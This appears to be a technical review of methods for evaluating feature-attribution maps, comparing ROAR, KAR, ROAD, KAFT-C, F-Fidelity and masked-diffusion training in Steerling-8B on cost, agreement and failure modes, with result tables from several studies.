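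They conclude that the remnants contain real statistical patterns in the datasets, even though they look meaningless to people. This favors KAR in one respect, because KAR doesn't reward maps for looking sensible. The pixels that sufficed for the ImageNet network were often near the borders or outside the object. For a pizza they lay on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a panda they included bamboo. A faithful map of a network that relies on such pixels would look wrong to a person but should still score well on KAR.

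With the same network, ROAR could give that map a poor score. If ROAR deletes the plate and the table, the pizza remains, and a retrained network can learn to recognise it. Carter and colleagues' result doesn't establish that this happens, because on the whole photograph the network may also use pixels beyond those that are enough to keep it confident.

Their comparison between networks bears most directly on what KAR measures. They showed the remnants that one ResNet-18 classified with 94.8% accuracy to other networks trained on whole images. A second ResNet-18, which differed only in its random starting weights, classified 25.8% of them correctly, a ResNet-20 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. Yet a network trained on remnants selected with a different architecture performed well for all six pairs of architectures they tried.

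Distribution shift explains part of the failure without retraining, because networks trained on whole images fall to chance accuracy (about 10%) when given a random 5% of the pixels. The success after retraining may come partly from how the pixels were chosen. Carter and colleagues selected pixels that supported the class the original network predicted, so the pixels' positions could reveal that prediction to the new network, much as masks do in the experiments of Rong and colleagues. Training a network on the positions alone would show how much they contribute.

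Either way, the retrained VGG16 did well on pixels chosen to explain a ResNet. Those pixels would have had a high KAR score as an explanation of the original VGG16, although it could classify few of the images from them. The two ResNet-18s also weaken Shah and colleagues' justification for retraining, that similar architectures learn similar classifiers. They had the same architecture and training data, but the pixels that were enough for one were rarely enough for the other.

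To control for this, one could run KAR or ROAR on maps from both the network under study and a second network trained separately on the same data. If both sets of maps scored equally well, the benchmark would be measuring what the architecture can learn from the data rather than anything specific to the network the maps were meant to explain.

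## The cost of retraining and the cheaper substitutes

Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of their 540 altered datasets, for a total of 2,700 training runs, 900 of them on ImageNet. Adding one more attribution method to their comparison would take 25 runs per original dataset for ROAR (five removal levels with five networks each) and another 25 for KAR. Scoring the maps of a second, separately trained network as a control would double both figures.

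Computing the maps also takes time. A deletion test on a fixed model needs maps only for the test images, or a sample of them. Cai and colleagues point out that retraining also requires a map for every training image, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million. For the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, with 25 steps for each of 15 noisy copies, one map takes 375 gradients. A gradient takes about as much computation as one training step on the same image, so the maps alone would take roughly as much computation as 375 passes through the training data.

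On text, computing the maps can take longer than training the model. In Madsen and colleagues' tests of RoBERTa on IMDB film reviews, a run took 8 minutes with random masking, which needs no maps. Computing the maps added about 2 minutes for the gradient and 122 minutes for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients used about two thirds of the computing time across the whole study.

Recursive ROAR also has to run its rounds one after another, because each round's maps come from the model trained in the previous round. Masking one token per round would handle redundancy best, but the Diabetes records average more than 2,200 tokens, so a full curve would take over 2,000 successive trainings for each method and random seed. Madsen and colleagues call this infeasible and stopped at ten tokens.

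### What the cost rules out

None of the later ROAR runs on photographs described above used the full ImageNet. For ROAR, the largest dataset was Birdsnap for Khakzar and colleagues and Food-101 for Rong and colleagues, while Zhang and colleagues used only CIFAR-10. Cai and colleagues chose small classifiers that they could train from scratch, and on ImageNet they used only tests that need less computation.

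Madsen and colleagues consider ROAR infeasible for SHAP, whose exact computation grows exponentially with the number of features. A sentence of 20 tokens has 2²⁰ subsets, or just over a million, and ROAR would need that calculation for every sentence in the training set. Approximations to SHAP avoid the full count, so this objection applies mainly to exact SHAP. Madsen and colleagues also expect ROAR to be difficult to apply to large language models such as T5, because these are generally hard to fine-tune. Recursive ROAR is therefore practical only for models that can be fine-tuned repeatedly and attribution methods that can run on the whole dataset.

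### Skipping retraining with ROAD

ROAD fills the removed pixels by noisy interpolation and then measures the original model's accuracy without retraining it. Rong and colleagues timed both benchmarks for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10. ROAR took 3,903 seconds on a single graphics card and ROAD took 33.3. At that rate, comparing eight methods would take almost nine hours with ROAR and about four and a half minutes with ROAD. The same test took 18 seconds with the average colour as the fill, so interpolation accounts for nearly half of ROAD's time.

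The evidence that ROAD can stand in for retraining is its rank correlation of 0.84 with a retrained test that uses the same fill (0.66 with the original ROAR). ROAD measures the accuracy of the model that produced the maps, whereas a retrained model may rely on other features. Where it does, a good test of the original model should disagree with retraining. The 0.84 correlation therefore supports using ROAD to predict what retraining would show, but it is weak evidence that ROAD ranks attribution methods correctly for the original model.

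Unlike retraining, ROAD does not ensure that the model has seen images like the altered ones, so the model's accuracy can still be low because the images are unfamiliar to it.

### Fine-tuning the explained model

Cai and colleagues keep some training but start it from the explained model instead of from random weights. Their keep-and-fine-tune test (KAFT) has four steps:

1. Compute attribution maps for a fifth of the training images and for the test images.
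2. Keep the highest-scored pixels in each image and set the rest to their values in the reference input.
3. Continue training the explained model on the altered images for 30 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the data.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

KAFT-C, a version that needs less compute, uses a tenth of the training images and ten epochs. It updates only the classification head, the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores.

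Cai and colleagues claim a 100-fold speed-up for KAFT-C over KAR. They calculated this from using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the epochs, rather than measuring training time. In their own experiments, full training took 30 epochs on MNIST, 80 on CIFAR-10 and 300 on STL10. Training for ten epochs on a tenth of the images therefore reduces the number of images processed by factors of 30, 80 and 300. For KAFT, the factors are 5, 13 and 50. Freezing most of the network also reduces the computation per training step.

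On CIFAR-10, KAFT-C reduces the number of attribution maps only fourfold, from the 60,000 that KAR needs to 15,000 (5,000 for training images and 10,000 for test images). With a slow method such as Integrated Gradients, computing these maps may take up most of the remaining time, which would keep the overall speed-up well below 80-fold.

To check whether the substitute tests agree with full retraining, Cai and colleagues ran all three on the same attribution maps. They kept 10% of the pixels and repeated each run five times. The table gives each method's accuracy lead over the random control ranking, in percentage points.

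| Dataset | Test | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | KAR | 15.76 | 18.72 | 20.37 |
| MNIST | KAFT | 31.60 | 38.82 | 43.00 |
| MNIST | KAFT-C | 26.28 | 41.35 | 63.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | KAR | 9.24 | 20.11 | 20.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | KAFT | 4.18 | 20.35 | 27.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | KAFT-C | 0.69 | 4.77 | 12.45 |
| STL10 | KAR | 0.23 | 2.52 | 11.80 |
| STL10 | KAFT | 2.40 | 3.15 | 8.71 |
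| STL10 | KAFT-C | 3.93 | 4.29 | 20.96 |

The three methods rank in the same order in every row, which Cai and colleagues take as a sign that the tests are coherent. But the comparison covers only three methods, and some of the gaps between them are within the noise. On STL10, the gradient and SmoothGrad differ by 0.36 points under KAFT-C, less than the standard deviation of either.

The comparison with the random control is less stable. On CIFAR-10, the gradient beats random by nine points under KAR and is about level with it under KAFT-C. On STL10, it is level with random under KAR and four points ahead under KAFT-C. So on two of the three datasets, a researcher using KAFT-C would reach a different conclusion than one using KAR about whether the gradient beats random. The check also covers only keeping pixels, not removing them.

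Updating only the last layer does little to adapt a model to the distribution shift on photographs. With a random 10% of the pixels left, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 63.34% after full retraining, 42.17% after fine-tuning and 19.12% after updating only the last layer, compared with 10% for chance. A low KAFT-C score can therefore mean that the frozen layers can't process the altered images, an ambiguity that retraining was supposed to remove.

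KAFT-C freezes every layer but the last, so the retrained model stays closer to the explained model. Cai and colleagues argue that the frozen layers can't reorganise around features the model never used. This is mostly right, but the new last layer can still draw on anything those layers compute. Suppose a cat classifier computes a signal for stripes on the tail, but its last layer gives that signal no weight. A new last layer could start using it, so a map that wrongly marks the tail might score well. KAFT-C therefore tests maps against the features inside the explained model, including those that don't affect its predictions.

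### The last-layer tests on ImageNet

The reduced computation let Cai and colleagues test six attribution methods on ImageNet with two pretrained networks, ResNet50 (76.13% accuracy on intact images) and Swin-T, a vision transformer (81.47%). They tested each method with two removal orders, plus a random control, at nine removal levels with five repetitions. Across both networks, this took 1,170 fine-tuning runs on a machine with one graphics card. Hooker and colleagues needed 900 full trainings for their ImageNet results.

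The comparison also includes two variants of Integrated Gradients: Expected Gradients, which averages over many reference inputs instead of using one, and Smoothed Integrated Gradients, which adds random noise to the points along the path. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 40% of the pixels removed. The "keep" columns show KAFT-C, which removes the pixels with the lowest signed scores, so higher accuracy is better. The "remove" columns show the last-layer test that removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores, so lower accuracy is better.

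| Ranking | ResNet50, keep | ResNet50, remove | Swin-T, keep | Swin-T, remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.27 | 43.27 | 51.62 | 51.62 |
| Gradient | 36.37 | 32.74 | 49.65 | 54.43 |
| SmoothGrad | 33.99 | 22.64 | 43.77 | 29.82 |
| Gradient × input | 46.20 | 29.21 | 55.90 | 53.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.89 | 25.72 | 57.39 | 54.91 |
| Expected Gradients | 51.13 | 25.17 | 67.75 | 50.36 |
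| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 57.55 | 22.26 | 69.33 | 38.52 |

Smoothed Integrated Gradients does best overall. SmoothGrad has the worst scores in both "keep" columns and the best or nearly the best in both "remove" columns. This is probably because KAFT-C deletes strongly negative pixels first, and for a plain or smoothed gradient those pixels can matter as much to the prediction as strongly positive ones. Cai and colleagues proposed keeping pixels to fix the sign issue in ROAR, but these results suggest it affects KAFT-C too.

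The ResNet50 results can also be roughly compared with full retraining. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions to remove their sign, Integrated Gradients became only slightly better than random on fully retrained networks. Under the last-layer test, it beats random by more than 17 points at 40% removal. The fill values and training recipes may differ, but such a large difference between the two tests suggests that the frozen layers can't use redundant pixels that a retrained network would learn to use. If so, the last-layer test makes a method look better than full retraining does.

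On Swin-T, Integrated Gradients stayed within about three points of random at every level of the removal test. In the keeping test, it beat random at all nine levels, by 2 to 7 points, with standard deviations of about 0.1. Its lead on ResNet50 reached about 17 points. Cai and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients was nearly indistinguishable from random in both tests on Swin-T, which is accurate for removal but too strong for keeping.

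One of their explanations for the poor result is saturation. If the network's output levels off early on the path from the reference input to the image, most of the averaged gradients come from the flat part, and the average is not much better than a single gradient. The scores fit this explanation, since Integrated Gradients and gradient × input are within two points of each other in both Swin-T columns. Expected Gradients and Smoothed Integrated Gradients, which follow other paths, do far better when the test keeps pixels. The test can therefore separate good maps from bad ones on this network, which makes a fault in Integrated Gradients more likely than a fault in the test. Cai and colleagues did not fully retrain Swin-T, so it is unknown whether retraining would rank the methods in the same order.

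### One round of fine-tuning on random masks

KAFT still needs a new round of fine-tuning for each method and each removal level. F-Fidelity (Zheng et al., ICLR 2025) needs only one. It fine-tunes the explained model on inputs with randomly chosen features masked, uses the fine-tuned copy to score every attribution method, and limits how much of each test input it removes. A comparison as large as that of Hooker and colleagues would take one round of fine-tuning per dataset instead of 900 trainings, and would need attribution maps only for the test inputs.

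Fine-tuning on random masks also reduces class information leakage, for the same reason as in EVAL-X. Limiting removal keeps the test inputs within the range that the fine-tuning covered, which addresses a weakness of EVAL-X.

The limit controls how much of an image is missing but not where. Random masking scatters the gaps, but when a map concentrates its highest scores on one object, removing those pixels leaves gaps that are close together, and the fine-tuned model has rarely seen such images. The limit also excludes the high removal levels at which methods differ most under ROAR. A test that stops early would miss most of SmoothGrad-Squared's lead on ImageNet, though this may matter little if much of that lead comes from compact masks.

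Accuracy is measured on the fine-tuned copy, while the maps come from the original model. Using the same copy for every method makes the comparison between them fairer, but it doesn't show that the copy relies on the same features as the original.

### Training the deployed model with masked inputs

No second model is needed if the deployed model is itself trained on masked inputs. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar added masked inputs during fine-tuning in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extend this to pretraining in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They note earlier findings that two models with the same accuracy can produce contradictory attributions for the same input, which is a reason not to apply results from a retrained model to the original.

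Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Most language models learn to predict the next token, and their training seldom includes gaps. Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, which learns to restore hidden tokens. For each training text, the procedure picks a noise level t between 0 and 1, masks every token independently with probability t, and penalises the model for wrong guesses at the masked positions:

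$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p_\theta(x^i \mid \mathbf{x}_t)\right]$$

Here M is the set of masked positions and **x**ₜ is the text with the masks in place. The attribution score of an input token is the change in the raw score ℓ of an output token y when a mask replaces the input token:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(\mathbf{x}) - \ell_y(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$$

The mask token is then both the reference input and the fill value, so the two can't differ in the way Cai and colleagues object to in ROAD.

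Varying the noise level matters because it exposes the model to every amount of removal. Suppose the levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that a text of n tokens loses exactly one particular set of k tokens is then

$$\int_0^1 t^k(1-t)^{n-k}\,dt = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}$$

For a particular pair of tokens in a 20-token sentence, this probability is 1 in 3,990, compared with about 1 in a million if training always masked each token with probability one half. The model therefore sees texts with only a few gaps often enough to learn from them, and it also sees texts that are almost entirely masked.

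Madsen, Ismail and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution. Its scores must predict how the model's output changes when the input changes, and the changed inputs must be of a kind the model was trained on. ROAR tries to meet the second condition by training new models on the changed inputs. Including masked inputs in the original training meets it without retraining, at least for random masks.

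Scoring every token of a 20-token input takes 21 runs of the finished model and no further training. Checking those scores against full retraining would take far more compute. Steerling-8B trained on 1.2 trillion tokens before its later training phases, so retraining 25 models for a single ROAR curve would take 30 trillion tokens.

The developer makes the tradeoff earlier, when building the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is the developers' own comparison, and it covers their whole method, including a component that routes predictions through named concepts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the masking on performance.

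The approach also can't explain a model already trained without masks. Fine-tuning that model on masked inputs produces a different one, which probably relies on different evidence. For example, often hiding the word "great" in film reviews during training encourages the model to use "liked" as well. If the model trained with masks is deployed, the attribution describes the deployed model, but that model may rely on more words than it would have without the masks.

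Redundancy can still make token scores misleading. Suppose the raw score for "positive" is 4 when either "great" or "liked" is present and 0 when both are missing. Masking either word alone changes nothing, so both get an attribution score of 0. Together, these scores predict that masking both words will also change nothing, but doing so lowers the raw score by 4. This fails the condition that scores predict the effect of a change. Detecting the failure takes one more run of the same model with both words masked, whereas ROAR would require training a new one.
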